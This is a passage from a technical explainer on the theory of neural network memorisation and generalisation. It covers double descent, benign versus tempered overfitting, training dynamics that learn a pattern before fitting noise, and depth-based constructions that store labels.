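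Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with MNIST experiments in which Aleksander Madry and colleagues trained networks of different sizes to withstand adversarial changes to the images. Accuracy on altered test images jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. With N = 60,000 training images and d = 784 pixels, Nd is about 47 million. But digit images vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels, and using an effective dimension between 15 and 150 instead gives roughly 1 to 10 million. That range is closer to the experimental results than the simple count of 60,000 parameters, though Bubeck and Sellke call the comparison highly speculative. The experiments measured test accuracy instead of the Lipschitz constant, and they limited how much each pixel could change instead of the total distance between the original and altered images.

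Smoothness alone guarantees little about test error. The network of narrow bumps fits every training label with a Lipschitz constant below 5, but a new random point almost never lies within a bump. The network therefore outputs zero at almost every new point, even if the labels follow a simple pattern.

Smoothness does help when the network is also small enough. Bubeck and Sellke use the same isoperimetry argument to bound the gap between training and test error by a quantity of order L√(p/(Nd)), up to logarithms and a term of order 1/√N. In the example, a network with 10,000 units has ten times as many parameters as there are points, so a bound based on √(p/N) is useless. If the network's Lipschitz constant is 1, the new bound gives a gap of about 0.1. By the law, such a network couldn't fit coin-flip labels. At a million units, a network can be smooth and still fit coin flips, and the bound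 no longer limits its test error.

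## Why does test error peak near the threshold and fall beyond it?

The bounds so far only give upper limits on test error, so they can't show how it changes as a network grows. For linear regression, we can calculate the test error exactly for any number of weights. It is highest when the number of weights is close to the number of data points, and one-hidden-layer networks often show the same pattern.

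### Linear regression with p features

Suppose each data point x has p features, drawn independently from a standard Gaussian, and its label is β·x plus noise with variance σ², where β is the true weight vector. Least squares gives a single best fit when there are fewer features than points. When there are more, many weight vectors fit all the labels exactly, and we take the minimum-norm solution, the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. Gradient descent started from zero finds the same solution, because each step changes the weights only by adding a combination of training points.

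Test error here means the average squared difference between the prediction and the noise-free label of a new point. By an exact formula from Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, the label noise contributes

- σ²p/(N − p − 1) when p is at most N − 2
- σ²N/(p − N − 1) when p is at least N + 2

and its average contribution is infinite in between. Leo Breiman and David Freedman had derived the first part in 1983. For N = 100, the contribution is about 1.0σ² with 50 features, 10σ² with 90, 11σ² with 110 and only 0.11σ² with 1,000.

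The peak occurs because the equations are nearly singular. To fit the noise in one label without changing the outputs at the other 99 points, the weights must move perpendicular to the feature vectors of those 99 points. If the perpendicular part of the point's own feature vector has length h, the weights must move by 1/h times the noise. With 100 features, there is only one perpendicular direction, so h is the size of a single Gaussian number and is often close to zero. With 1,000 features, there are 901 perpendicular directions and h is about 30, so a small movement is enough. The average of 1/h² is 1/(p − N − 1), and summing this over the N labels gives the second formula.

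The peak also means that more data can make predictions worse. With 90 features, raising the number of points from 50 to 100 increases the noise contribution from 1.3σ² to 10σ².

### Larger is not always better

Beyond the threshold, the fit also loses part of the true signal. The minimum-norm weights lie in the N-dimensional space spanned by the training points. On average, a random N-dimensional subspace captures a fraction N/p of ‖β‖², the squared length of the true weights. The part it misses adds a bias of ‖β‖²(1 − N/p) to the test error.

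The table gives the errors for 100 points with σ² = 1 and ‖β‖² = 5. The last column is for ridge regression, which adds a penalty proportional to the sum of squared weights. The size of the penalty is chosen to minimise the test error. Those values come from the formula for large N and p.

| Features | Noise | Bias | Total | Ridge, best penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 1.02 | 0 | 1.02 | 0.74 |
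| 90 | 10.0 | 0 | 10.0 | 1.59 |
| 110 | 11.1 | 0.45 | 11.6 | 1.98 |
| 180 | 1.27 | 2.22 | 3.49 | 2.93 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 4.50 | 4.61 | 4.59 |

Always predicting zero would give an error of 5. The total error falls after the peak but starts to rise again at about 180 features, and the smallest model in the table has the lowest error. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) shows that if ‖β‖² is no larger than σ², the minimum-norm fit is worse than predicting zero at every size beyond the threshold.

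In the table, every feature matters and the total signal stays the same, so each row is a different problem. Fixing the problem and giving the model more of the relevant features is closer to practice. Belkin and colleagues consider 40 points, 100 relevant features with ‖β‖² = 1, and noise of variance 0.04. When a model uses p randomly chosen features, the effect of the others acts as extra noise. By their formula, the error is 1 with no features, 1.7 with 20, about 26 with 38, and 0.63 with all 100. The largest model is best here only because the features are chosen at random. If the squared weight of the jth feature is proportional to 1/j² and the model takes the most important features first, the error is about 0.08 with 14 features.

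Hastie and colleagues also study features that are noisy measurements of a few hidden variables. Each new feature then adds information about the same variables, and for natural settings the error keeps falling as p grows beyond N. They consider this closer to how neural networks behave.

### Penalties and early stopping

The ridge column has no peak. A penalty discourages the very large weights needed to fit noise in the nearly singular directions, so the model no longer fits every label exactly. With independent features of equal variance, Hastie and colleagues prove that ridge regression with the best penalty has lower test error than the minimum-norm fit at every ratio of features to points. We don't know the best penalty in practice, but they show that choosing one by cross-validation, which tests each candidate on held-out points, works as well as using the best penalty in the limit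 of large data sets.

Stopping gradient descent early has a similar effect. With 100 points and 100 features, the largest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix is close to 400 and the smallest is typically about 0.003. Gradient descent therefore needs more than 100,000 steps to fit much of the noise in the weakest direction. If training stops well before that, the weights stay moderate and the peak largely disappears.

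So the peak appears when training fits the labels as closely as possible, noise included, and isn't an unavoidable result of having about as many parameters as data points. Exact fits still do well far beyond the threshold, where a penalty adds little. At 1,000 features, the best penalty lowers the error only from 4.61 to 4.59. In the hidden-variable model, the best penalty shrinks to zero when there are very many features, so an exact fit is best.

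### Double descent in networks

In a random features model, p is the number of hidden units m, and in the neural tangent model it is md. With 60,000 points in 784 dimensions, the peak should occur near 60,000 hidden units for random features and near 77 for the neural tangent model. The features in these models aren't independent Gaussians, so the formulas above don't apply exactly, but the equations become nearly singular in the same way.

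Test error first follows the U shape familiar from statistics textbooks, peaks at the interpolation threshold, and then falls again. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues named this pattern double descent in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018). The peak was known earlier. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) lists related work going back to a 1989 paper by Vallet and colleagues on the pseudo-inverse, which gives the minimum-norm solution.

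Belkin and colleagues fitted random features models to 10,000 MNIST digits. With 10,000 features, the model had just enough features to fit the training data exactly, but it had no predictive ability. With more features, it became more accurate than the best model below the threshold, and a kernel method equivalent to using infinitely many features was more accurate still. The size of the fitted weights also peaked at the threshold and fell beyond it.

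They attribute the second descent to this fall in weight size. A larger model contains more functions that fit the data, so the minimum-norm rule can choose a smoother one. In a one-dimensional example with 10 points, going from 40 random ReLU features to 4,000 reduced the scaled length of the weight vector from about 695 to 159, and the fitted curve looked smoother. A smoother fit helps only if the true function is also smooth in the relevant sense.

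Belkin and colleagues also trained networks with one hidden layer on 4,000 digits. The networks had ten outputs, one per class, so an exact fit meant solving 40,000 equations. Training error reached zero at about 40,000 parameters, or about 50 hidden units, which is ten times N/d. Test error peaked there and then fell. But the researchers warn that the curve is hard to observe in trained networks, because small networks often get stuck in poor solutions and regularisation can hide the peak.

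In *The generalization error of random features regression*, Mei and Montanari (2019) calculated the test error precisely for the case where N, d and the number of units grow in proportion. Their result reproduces the whole curve, including the peak near the threshold.

### Why the tangent model can ignore the noise it fits

Montanari and Zhong determined the test error of the neural tangent model beyond the threshold. The ReLU kernel from the section on gradient descent shows how it can fit noise and still predict well. For random points with N far below d², the kernel matrix is roughly (C + I)/4, where C contains the cosines between data points and I is the identity matrix. The minimum-norm fit predicts

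f(x) = Σᵢ cᵢ K(xᵢ, x),

with coefficients cᵢ that make f match every training label. At a new point x, K(xᵢ, x) is about a quarter of the cosine between xᵢ and x, so f is nearly a linear function there. The identity part of the kernel contributes only at the training points, where it makes up the difference between this linear function and the label. The coefficients solve (C + I)c = 4y, where y is the list of labels, and these are the equations of linear ridge regression with penalty 1. The model therefore behaves like a penalised linear fit almost everywhere, with a narrow correction at each training point.

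The general theorem has the same form and holds under the conditions that make the kernel invertible. If N is well above d^ℓ and well below d^(ℓ+1), the test error of the minimum-norm fit is close to that of ridge regression with polynomials of degree ℓ. The ridge penalty comes from the parts of ψ with degree above ℓ, which are too complicated for the model to learn from N points but let it fit the remaining errors, including noise. A finite network differs from an infinitely wide one by at most order √(N/(md)), up to logarithms, so adding units helps little once md is far above N.

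For 4,000 points in 500 dimensions, a linear target with ‖β‖ = 1 and noise of variance 0.25, the formula gives a test error of 0.043 for a very wide ReLU tangent model. Ordinary least squares on the 500 inputs, which doesn't fit the labels exactly, gives 0.036. Montanari and Zhong ran this problem with up to 1,000 hidden units and several penalties, and the tangent model's error closely matched that of linear ridge regression.

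In another experiment, they fitted ReLU tangent models to points in 20 dimensions. The target had parts of degree 1, 2 and 4, which made up 40%, 40% and 20% of its variance. The test error peaked where md was about N, which with 4,304 points means about 215 units. The peak was so high that they cut off the plot at twice the target's variance. As the width grew further, the error fell quickly to the value for an infinitely wide network. The peak is an experimental result, since the theorem covers only networks beyond the threshold.

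That error never came close to zero, although the target was simple. In 20 dimensions, 4,304 points fall between d² = 400 and d³ = 8,000, so by the degree rule the model can learn at most a quadratic function. It misses the target's degree-4 part, which alone leaves an error of 20% of the variance. With 60,000 random points in 784 dimensions, a tangent model of any width can learn only a linear function. The theorem doesn't apply to networks whose first-layer weights change substantially during training, and these networks can learn other functions.

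### When is fitting noise harmless?

In the table, fitting noise added little test error at 1,000 features, but the model also lost most of the signal. A model can fit the noise with little harm and still keep the signal only if the data have a few strong directions that carry the signal and many weak ones that can absorb the noise. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) made this condition precise for the minimum-norm fit in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*.

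Suppose a linear model is fit to 1,000 points with 10 strong features of variance 1 and 100,000 weak features of variance 0.0001. Each point's weak features form a vector with squared length about 10. The inner product of two different points' weak vectors is typically about 0.03 in size, so the vectors are nearly perpendicular. The model can fit the noise in a label by adding that point's weak vector, multiplied by a tenth of the noise, to the weak features' weights. This changes the prediction at a new point by about 0.003 times the noise. The changes from all 1,000 labels have random signs, and together they add about 0.01σ² to the expected squared error, where σ² is the noise variance. The noise also disturbs the 10 strong weights, which adds another 0.01σ². The weak features act like a ridge penalty of 10 and shrink the strong weights by about 1%.

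In general, let λ₁, λ₂, … be the variances of the data along its main directions, from largest to smallest. Set aside the first k directions, with k as small as possible such that the sum of the remaining variances is at least a constant times N times the largest of them. The noise then contributes, up to a constant factor,

σ²(k/N + N/R), with R = (Σᵢ λᵢ)² / Σᵢ λᵢ²,

where both sums run over the remaining directions. R is the effective number of weak directions, and it equals their actual number if their variances are equal. In the example, k is 10 and R is 100,000, which gives 0.02σ². For the noise to do little harm, k must be much smaller than N and R much larger. For the signal to survive, the total variance must also be small compared with N times the largest variance.

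These requirements conflict. If the variances fall off like 1/k², too few weak directions remain, and fitting noise raises test error even with unlimited data. If they fall off like 1/k, their sum is infinite. For a fixed distribution with infinitely many directions, the requirements are met together only in a narrow range between these cases, such as 1/(k ln² k). They are much easier to meet if the number of dimensions is finite but grows faster than N. A tangent model with N/d hidden units has only about N directions, so it has no extra ones to absorb the noise.

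### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

Overfitting is benign if a method fits noisy labels and its test error still approaches the lowest possible value as N grows. It is tempered if the test error settles at a higher value that is still better than guessing, and catastrophic if a classifier ends up no better than guessing or a regression error grows without limit. Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022) argue in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* that overfitting is not benign for many real methods. A regression model kept exactly at the interpolation threshold overfits catastrophically.

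The nearest-neighbour rule is tempered. If noise flips 10% of the labels, the nearest training point has a wrong label about 10% of the time, however many points there are. Mallinar and colleagues found similar behaviour in a deep image classifier trained to tell animals from vehicles with some labels flipped. Its test error rose with the share of flipped labels, and the effect persisted as the training set grew. The networks they trained to an exact fit were tempered, while those they stopped training early were benign.

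Mallinar and colleagues also calculated that the kernel of an infinitely wide ReLU tangent model is tempered in any fixed dimension, with an excess error that shrinks like 1/d. This is consistent with the benign results, because most proofs of benign overfitting let the dimension grow with the number of points, while Mallinar and colleagues hold it fixed, as it is for a real data set.

Benign and tempered fits to the same noisy labels memorise about the same amount of noise, which *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) measures in bits. If noise flips 10% of binary labels at random, every exact fit to 60,000 labels stores about 28,000 bits of noise. In a benign fit, this noise has almost no effect on predictions at new points, while in a tempered fit a fixed share of it affects them.

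Very large models can store the training inputs as well as the labels. In *A Law of Data Reconstruction for Random Features (and Beyond)*, Iurada, Bombari and colleagues (2026) trained random features models on 100 CIFAR-10 images, each with 3,072 numbers. The models fitted the labels once they had 100 parameters. From the weights of a model with about 3 million parameters, ten times Nd, they could reconstruct all 100 images. They prove that somewhat more than Nd parameters are enough for reconstruction, the same order that the law of robustness requires for a smooth fit. Widening a network far beyond the threshold can therefore make its training data easier to recover, even when it improves the network's predictions.

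### Trained networks with one hidden layer

Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett (2022), in *Benign Overfitting without Linearity*, proved that networks trained by gradient descent can overfit benignly, even when their weights move far from the starting values. The points form two clusters centred at μ and −μ, and an adversary may corrupt a small constant fraction of the labels. The hidden units are smoothed leaky ReLUs, which keep a small positive slope where a ReLU is flat, and only the first layer is trained. The network reaches zero training error, and its test error is at most

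η + 2 exp(−N‖μ‖⁴/(Cd)),

where η is the noise rate and C is a constant. No classifier can do better than η if the noise flips labels at random. In the proof, the losses of all examples fall at about the same rate, so the corrupted ones never dominate training.

The result holds for any width, even one unit, because it requires d to be at least of order N² log N. For 1,000 points, that is about 7 million dimensions even if the constant is 1. With that many dimensions, a single hidden unit can fit any binary labels, so the N/d count is irrelevant.

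Kornowski, Yehudai and Shamir (2023), in *From Tempered to Benign Overfitting in ReLU Neural Networks*, studied how the result depends on dimension. In their problem, the true label is always +1, noise flips a fraction of the labels to −1, and the error is how often the trained network outputs the wrong sign at a new point. Once the network fits all the labels, further training with the logistic loss moves it towards solutions with small weights for a given margin, so they analysed such networks.

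In one dimension, overfitting is tempered. Suppose a flipped point lies between two correctly labeled points. If the network locally minimizes the size of its weights, its output runs in a straight line from −1 at the flipped point to +1 at the next point, so half of that gap gets the wrong sign. As N grows, the gaps shrink but become more numerous, and the total error stays proportional to the fraction of flipped labels.

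When d is at least of order N², up to logarithms, overfitting is benign if only a small fraction of the labels are flipped and the weights are nearly as small as possible. The network can use its biases to output a positive value almost everywhere, so it needs input weights only to correct the flipped points. This takes much less total weight than fitting every point separately. A new point is nearly perpendicular to all the training points, so the corrections hardly affect it.

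This argument needs the biases. Without them, a network with two ReLU units that fits even one flipped label must be wrong on at least half of all new points. One of its units needs a negative output weight, so the output can be positive only where the other unit is on, which is at most half of the sphere.

In experiments, overfitting changed gradually from tempered to benign as the dimension increased relative to N. With 500 points in 250, 2,000 or 10,000 dimensions, networks with 50 and 3,000 units had almost the same test error. N/d was at most 2 in these tests, so both widths were well past the threshold. When nearly half of the labels were flipped, the error stayed well above zero even in the highest dimension. Kornowski and colleagues left open what happens in any fixed dimension above one, or when d grows only in proportion to N.

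## When does training learn the pattern, and when does it fit the noise?

The results on benign and tempered overfitting describe networks that already fit every label. Gradient descent takes time to fit them all, and a network may predict better partway through training than at the end. Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, track the test error of wide one-hidden-layer networks throughout training. In their calculations, a network that starts with small weights learns the pattern first, fits the noise much later, and loses part of the pattern in the process.

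### Following the weights through training

The inputs are Gaussian points in d dimensions. Each label is φ(u·x) plus noise of variance τ², where u is an unknown direction of length 1 and φ is a fixed curve. The network computes

f(x) = (1/m) Σⱼ aⱼ ψ(wⱼ·x),

and every wⱼ has length 1. Because of the factor 1/m, output weights of about 1 are enough for outputs of ordinary size. Both layers train by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. N/(md) stays fixed as the network gets wider. In most of the examples it is 0.3, so the network has about 3.3N/d hidden units.

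In one example, φ and ψ are the same function. The target has variance 1.07, of which 0.90 comes from a linear part and 0.17 from a cubic part, and the noise has variance 0.09. Test error here means the mean squared difference between the prediction and a new noisy label, so it can't go below 0.09.

The error at a data point, yᵢ − f(xᵢ), is a random function of the weights, because the point and its noise are random. Montanari and Urbani replace it with a Gaussian random function that has the same mean and covariance. The covariance depends on the weight vectors only through their inner products. If the weight vectors of two units have inner product q, the units' outputs have covariance h(q), which is 0.9q + q³/6 in the example.

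When N and d are large, the inner products between weight vectors at different times follow a closed system of equations. If all units start with the same output weight and random directions, the number of equations does not grow with m. The derivation and most of the analysis for large m are heuristic, but the predicted curves closely match runs of stochastic gradient descent on real networks, including some with 200 inputs.

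### Three stages from small initial weights

Suppose that the output weights start at 1, and measure time so that the network learns the pattern in a time of order 1. Training then has three stages:

1. At times of order 1, the weight vectors turn towards u. Training and test error fall together, and in the example both approach 0.09.
2. Between times of order 1 and order m, the training error falls slowly and the output weights grow. The gap between training and test error stays small, and the test error hardly changes.
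3. From times of order m, the output weights reach order √m, the training error falls to zero and the test error rises. The component of each weight vector along u, called v, shrinks to order 1/√m.

Montanari and Urbani call the loss in the third stage "feature unlearning." The covariance between the network's output and the target is a·h(v), where h is the covariance function and a is the common output weight. In the example, this equals 0.9av + av³/6. After the first stage, a and v are both close to 1. In the numerical solutions, av stays close to 1 during the third stage while v shrinks, so the linear term barely changes and the cubic term falls like 1/m. The network still computes the linear part of the pattern but has lost the rest. The tangent model in the previous section also learns only a linear function when N is well below d².

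Their formula gives a final test error of about 0.09 + 0.17 + 0.17γ² in the example, where γ is the final value of a/√m. The first term is the noise in the new label, and the second is the lost cubic part. The third comes from the nonlinear parts of the units, which fit the training noise and add errors at new points. The total is at least 0.26, nearly three times the error after the first stage.

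*Dichotomy of Feature Learning and Unlearning* (2026) continues this work by analyzing fast and slow variables under stochastic gradient descent, and contrasts learning and unlearning trajectories.

### Why noise takes longer to fit

Suppose first that the labels are pure noise of variance τ². As in the bound on total weight, the output weights must make up for how weakly any single unit correlates with the noise. For a linear unit, the average product of its output and the noise is at most about τ√(d/N), so the average output weight must be at least about

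τ√(N/d) = τ√m × √(N/(md)).

Since N/(md) is fixed, this is of order √m. Bartlett's bound gives the same order for other units. With 1,000 units, N/(md) = 0.3 and τ = 0.3, the output weights must average about 5 if we ignore the constant, compared with only 1 for the pattern.

The same weak correlation slows the growth of the output weights. Gradient flow changes aⱼ at a rate of N/(md) times the average product of the network's error and the unit's output. This average is of order 1 while there is a pattern to learn, but at most of order 1/√m when only noise is left. At a rate of order 1/√m, the weights take a time of order m to grow to order √m. For pure noise with τ = 0.6, the calculated rate is about 0.22/√m. The constant in this rate is the lowest energy that gradient descent reaches in a standard spin-glass model, because each hidden unit moves like an independent copy of that model.

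Montanari and Urbani conclude that larger networks start to overfit later when N/(md) is fixed. But at a fixed ratio, doubling the width also doubles the number of data points. If only the width grows, the rough estimate above still gives a time of order m for fitting the noise, but learning the pattern now takes a time of order md/N. Both times grow in proportion to m, so fitting the noise takes about N/d times as long as learning the pattern, whatever the width. On this estimate, overfitting is delayed relative to learning by adding data, but not by adding units alone.

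The proven result is weaker than the calculated one. For bounded units and small initial weights, the gap between training and test error provably stays small up to times well below m^(1/4), where m is the number of hidden units. For 10,000 units, m^(1/4) is 10, while the calculation puts the start of overfitting at a time of order 10,000.

### How large the output weights must be

To find out when gradient flow can fit pure noise, Montanari and Urbani froze the output weights at γ√m and trained only the first layer. The equations predict a sharp threshold γ*, above which the training error falls to zero and below which it stalls at a positive value. The threshold rises with N/(md). They located the threshold by measuring how long training took to bring the error below 10⁻⁷ of the noise variance. This time grows like the inverse square of the distance to the threshold, so they extrapolated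 to the γ at which it becomes infinite.

If the output weights are trainable and start below the threshold, they grow slowly until γ is about γ*, and the training error then reaches zero. Everything else adjusts quickly, so at each moment the training error is close to the value it would settle at if the output weights were frozen. Whether the two agree exactly for very wide networks is an open question. Training therefore ends with roughly the smallest output weights that let gradient flow fit the noise. This is similar to the bias toward small weights in the minimum-norm account of double descent, but here it doesn't preserve the nonlinear part of the pattern.

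They also froze the output weights at 1 and kept N/d fixed as the network grew. For noise of variance 1 and units with h(q) = 0.3q + q²/2, gradient flow could fit the noise only up to N = 1.18d, even in the limit of infinite width. In 1,000 dimensions, that is 1,180 points. By parameter count, 1,000 hidden units would be enough to fit about a million points, but that count puts no limit on the weights.

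### Large initial weights

Now suppose the output weights start at γ₀√m, the scale needed to fit noise. Tiny changes in the first layer then change the output a lot, as in the neural tangent model. The network learns the best linear approximation to the target in a time of about 1/m, and training and test error fall together.

At times of order 1, the weight vectors move a long way, but perpendicular to u. The training error keeps falling while the test error stays constant. The network is fitting the noise and the cubic part of the target, which acts as extra noise and raises the effective noise variance in the example from 0.09 to 0.26. If γ₀ is large enough for that much noise, the training error reaches zero at this stage. Otherwise the output weights have to grow first, which again takes a time of order m.

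For γ₀ = 1, the formula gives a test error of 0.09 + 0.17 + 0.17, or about 0.42. The same network could reach 0.09 on the same data if its weights started small and training stopped early enough. Greater width doesn't help either. When the target has a quadratic part, the calculated test error is lowest at a moderate width and then rises towards its infinite-width value, because the units point slightly towards u and fit some of the quadratic part only in a finite network.

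### Rules and exceptions

In Montanari and Urbani's work, a network gains nothing by fitting noise. But some labels that break a rule are worth memorizing, such as the past tenses of irregular verbs. Gabriele Farné, Fabrizio Boncoraglio and Lenka Zdeborová study such cases in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*.

The training set has N Gaussian points in d dimensions. With probability 1 − ε, a point's label is the sign of w*·x, where w* is an unknown weight vector. With probability ε, a coin flip decides the label. The training data don't mark which labels are random, so for training this is the same as ordinary label noise that flips a fraction ε/2 of the labels. The scoring is different, and counts two kinds of error: the share of random training labels that the model gets wrong, and the share of new points on which its prediction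 differs from the sign of w*·x.

A linear model with d weights can store all the exceptions only if there are few enough points. With the square loss the limit stays at N/d = 1 for every ε, because even w* doesn't give outputs of exactly −1 or +1. With the hinge loss, the limit α = N/d solves

1 = α[½ − ((1 − ε)/π) arctan(α(1 − ε)/π)].

If all labels are random, α is 2, the capacity Cover found for a single threshold unit. It is 3.8 if 10% of the labels are random and 8.5 if 1% are. As the fraction ε of random labels tends to 0, α grows like (2π²/(3ε))^(1/3).

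The model stores fewer exceptions as this limit rises. In 784 dimensions it can fit 1,568 points if all the labels are random. When ε is 0.01 it can fit about 6,700 points, but only 67 of them have random labels. Points that follow the rule are easy to fit together because w* has the right sign at all of them. Each exception that disagrees with the rule forces the weights away from w*.

Farné and colleagues then study random features models, mostly in the limit of infinite width, where the models become kernel methods. The table gives error rates from their formulas for the square loss, with 2.2 points per dimension and a tenth of the labels random. The penalty is on the sum of squared weights, and "best" means best for new points.

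| Model | Penalty | Random labels wrong | New points wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | None | 19.6% | 22.9% |
| Linear | Best | 24.4% | 20.8% |
| erf kernel | None | 0% | 22.1% |
| erf kernel | Best | 16.7% | 20.8% |
| ReLU kernel | None | 0% | 21.2% |
| ReLU kernel | Best | 1.3% | 20.8% |

A learner given the process that generates the data, but not w*, can get no lower than 20.1% error on new points. The ReLU kernel comes within about one percentage point of that, even though it fits every exception in the training data.

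As in the tangent model, the linear part of the kernel learns the rule, while the nonlinear part fits the exceptions and acts as a ridge penalty on the linear part. With no explicit penalty, this built-in penalty equals the ratio of the nonlinear part's strength to the linear part's. The ratio is 0.09 for erf units and 0.36 for ReLU units, and the best value for these data is π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1, or 0.94. A kernel with exactly that ratio fits every exception without increasing test error. The ReLU tangent kernel has a ratio of 1, so it should come very close to this result. With the hinge loss, no kernel quite achieves both optima at once.

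Storing the exceptions doesn't change how fast the test error falls with more data either. For the square loss and ε = 0.1, the error falls like 0.31/√(N/d) for every kernel and every fixed penalty, including a vanishing one. The best possible error falls faster, like 0.67/(N/d). With 100 points per dimension, the two errors are about 3.1% and 0.7%. Numerical results suggest that the error falls no faster with the hinge loss.

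Farné and colleagues also trained convolutional networks on 6,144 CIFAR-10 images. Cats and dogs had their true labels, while a fifth of the images showed cars with random labels. After training, they froze the features and refitted only the output layer with different penalties. With random, untrained features, the penalty that worked best on new cats and dogs left the model wrong on a substantial share of the random labels. The features of a trained two-layer network reduced this trade-off, and those of a four-layer network removed it. But all the random labels were on cars, and none of the test images showed cars, so it would be a harder test to give random labels to some of the cats and dogs.

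### Why one pattern survives and the other does not

The two theories largely agree about networks that fit every label. In both, such a network keeps the linear part of the pattern when N is proportional to d. The rule in the Rules-and-Facts model depends on a linear function of the input, so the network keeps it. Montanari and Urbani's target also has a nonlinear part, which their network can learn only by turning its weight vectors towards u. A kernel method has fixed features, so it cannot learn the nonlinear part from so few points, and fitting every label cannot make it lose that part.

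The test error also depends on the network's width. The kernels correspond to infinitely many hidden units, and their corrections at the training points don't affect predictions at new points. With 3.3N/d units, the corrections add 0.17γ² to the test error in the example. More units per data point lower the threshold γ* and so reduce this term, but according to the formula they don't recover the cubic part.

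Differences in scoring also make the results look further apart than they are. Montanari and Urbani compare the final network with the same network earlier in training, when it had the lowest possible error. Stopping training at that point would avoid the overfitting, but the network would fail the Rules-and-Facts test because its training error would still be at the noise level and it would have stored almost none of the exceptions.

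Capacity limits don't prevent a trained network from both learning the pattern and fitting the noise. In Montanari and Urbani's example, one hidden unit that points along u, with an output weight of m, computes the whole pattern. The other m − 1 units can then fit the noise, and they have less of it to fit than a network that has lost the cubic part. The analysis can't produce this split because all units start with the same output weight and the equations keep them statistically identical throughout training. It is not known whether gradient descent would find the split from a less symmetric start. Farné and colleagues likewise leave open how well a wide network with a trainable first layer would perform on their data.

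## Does the count carry over to real data and deeper networks?

The N/d count is for networks with one hidden layer, points in general position and labels without a pattern. Real labels have patterns, and most networks in use have many layers. If the classes are well separated, the required size may not grow with N. With enough layers, about √N parameters can fit any binary labels on N separated points.

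### Classes that form clusters

When the points of a class form a few tight clusters, a network can treat each cluster almost like a single point. Dirksen and colleagues used this idea to derive a bound for two-class data and networks with two hidden layers of threshold units. They cover the two classes with M₋ and M₊ balls, each centred on a point of the class it covers. A ball's radius can be at most a small constant times the distance from its centre to the nearest centre in the other class, reduced by a logarithmic factor. A few large balls are therefore enough far from the boundary between the classes, but balls near it must be small.

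Their algorithm builds the network without knowing the balls:

1. Draw random hyperplanes, one for each unit in the first layer. Stop when every pair of a negative and a positive point has a unit that is off at the negative point and on at the positive one.
2. Pick a random negative point z. For an input x, count the first-layer units that are off at z but on at x. Add a second-layer unit that fires if this count is lower than at every positive point.
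3. Discard the negative points at which the new unit fires, and repeat step 2 until none remain.
4. Output −1 if any second-layer unit fires and +1 otherwise.

With many hyperplanes, the count in step 2 is roughly proportional to the distance between x and z, so each second-layer unit fires inside a ball around z that reaches almost to the nearest positive point. This clears at least one ball of the covering, so the second layer needs at most M₋ units. The first layer needs order (R/δ) log(M₋M₊) units, plus a term for the size of the clusters, where R is the largest distance of a point from the origin and δ is the smallest distance between centres of opposite classes.

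N doesn't appear in the bound, so a network of fixed size can fit any number of points from the same clusters. This is consistent with the counting bounds because those apply to networks that must fit every labelling.

For arbitrary labels, each ball may contain only one point. The bound on the number of units then grows slightly faster than N, so it's much worse than N/d. The method can also miss other kinds of simple structure. In one test, the two classes lay on parallel lines that were closer together than neighbouring points on the same line. A single threshold unit could separate them, but the algorithm used one second-layer unit for every negative point.

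Dirksen and colleagues also tried two interleaved half-moons in the plane, where the required width stopped growing only at about 800,000 points. On MNIST digits, the second layer levelled off when the task was to tell 1s from 9s, but it kept growing almost in proportion to N for 1s and 8s. For most pairs of digits, it did not level off completely. MNIST may have too few images to show the levelling off, or some classes may overlap.

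### Networks that ignore shifts

A translation-invariant network gives the same output for an image and any shifted copy of it, so it can't fit different labels to the two, however large it is, even if the images are in general position. For such a network, N should count an image and its shifted copies as one point.

In a 2026 follow-up, Dirksen and colleagues adapted the covering to convolutional networks with this property. They measured the distance between two images after shifting one to match the other as closely as possible, so one ball also covers all the shifted copies of its points. To test the effect, they added three shifted copies of every image to the data. On MNIST, the fully connected version then needed 3.98 times as many second-layer units as the convolutional version needed filters. On CIFAR-10, the ratio was 3.92. Both ratios are close to 4, the number of copies of each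 image including the original.

On the original images, the convolutional networks needed more parameters in total, because each second-layer filter has a weight for every position in the image. The objects in both data sets are already centred, so the networks have few shifts to exploit.

In the same experiments, a modest number of second-layer units fitted the first 90% of the MNIST images, but each further image needed about one more unit. On CIFAR-10, this one-unit-per-image growth began after only about 40% of the images. The algorithm therefore treats most CIFAR-10 photographs much like arbitrary points. But pixel distance is a poor measure of similarity between photographs, so another kind of covering might need far fewer pieces.

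### Packing labels into digits

Extra layers help even when the labels have no pattern. A deep network can bend its output far more often than a shallow one with the same number of units. In the first section, 60,000 equally spaced points on a line with alternating labels needed at least 59,998 ReLU units in one hidden layer. Now take the function

T(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − ½),

which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Applying T twice gives two such triangles, and applying it 16 times gives 32,768. If the points are 1/65,536 apart, the output alternates between 0 and 1 from one point to the next. Sixteen hidden layers of two units each, or 32 units in all, therefore fit all 60,000 labels.

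Alternating labels are a special case. For arbitrary labels, Gal Vardi, Gilad Yehudai and Ohad Shamir store the labels in the digits of a few weights and use triangle functions to read them out. The sawtooth unit described earlier reads digits with its infinitely many teeth, while a ReLU network has to build the teeth layer by layer. The construction in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks* works like this:

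1. Project the points onto a line and stretch it until neighbouring points are at least 2 apart. Rounding down then gives every point a different whole number as its position.
2. Divide the line into about √N intervals with about √N points each. For each interval, write the positions of its points one after another as the digits of one large number, and their labels as the digits of another. A chain of layers finds the interval that contains the input and passes on its two numbers.
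3. A second chain of layers reads the positions one at a time. When a position matches the input, the network outputs the label stored in the same place.

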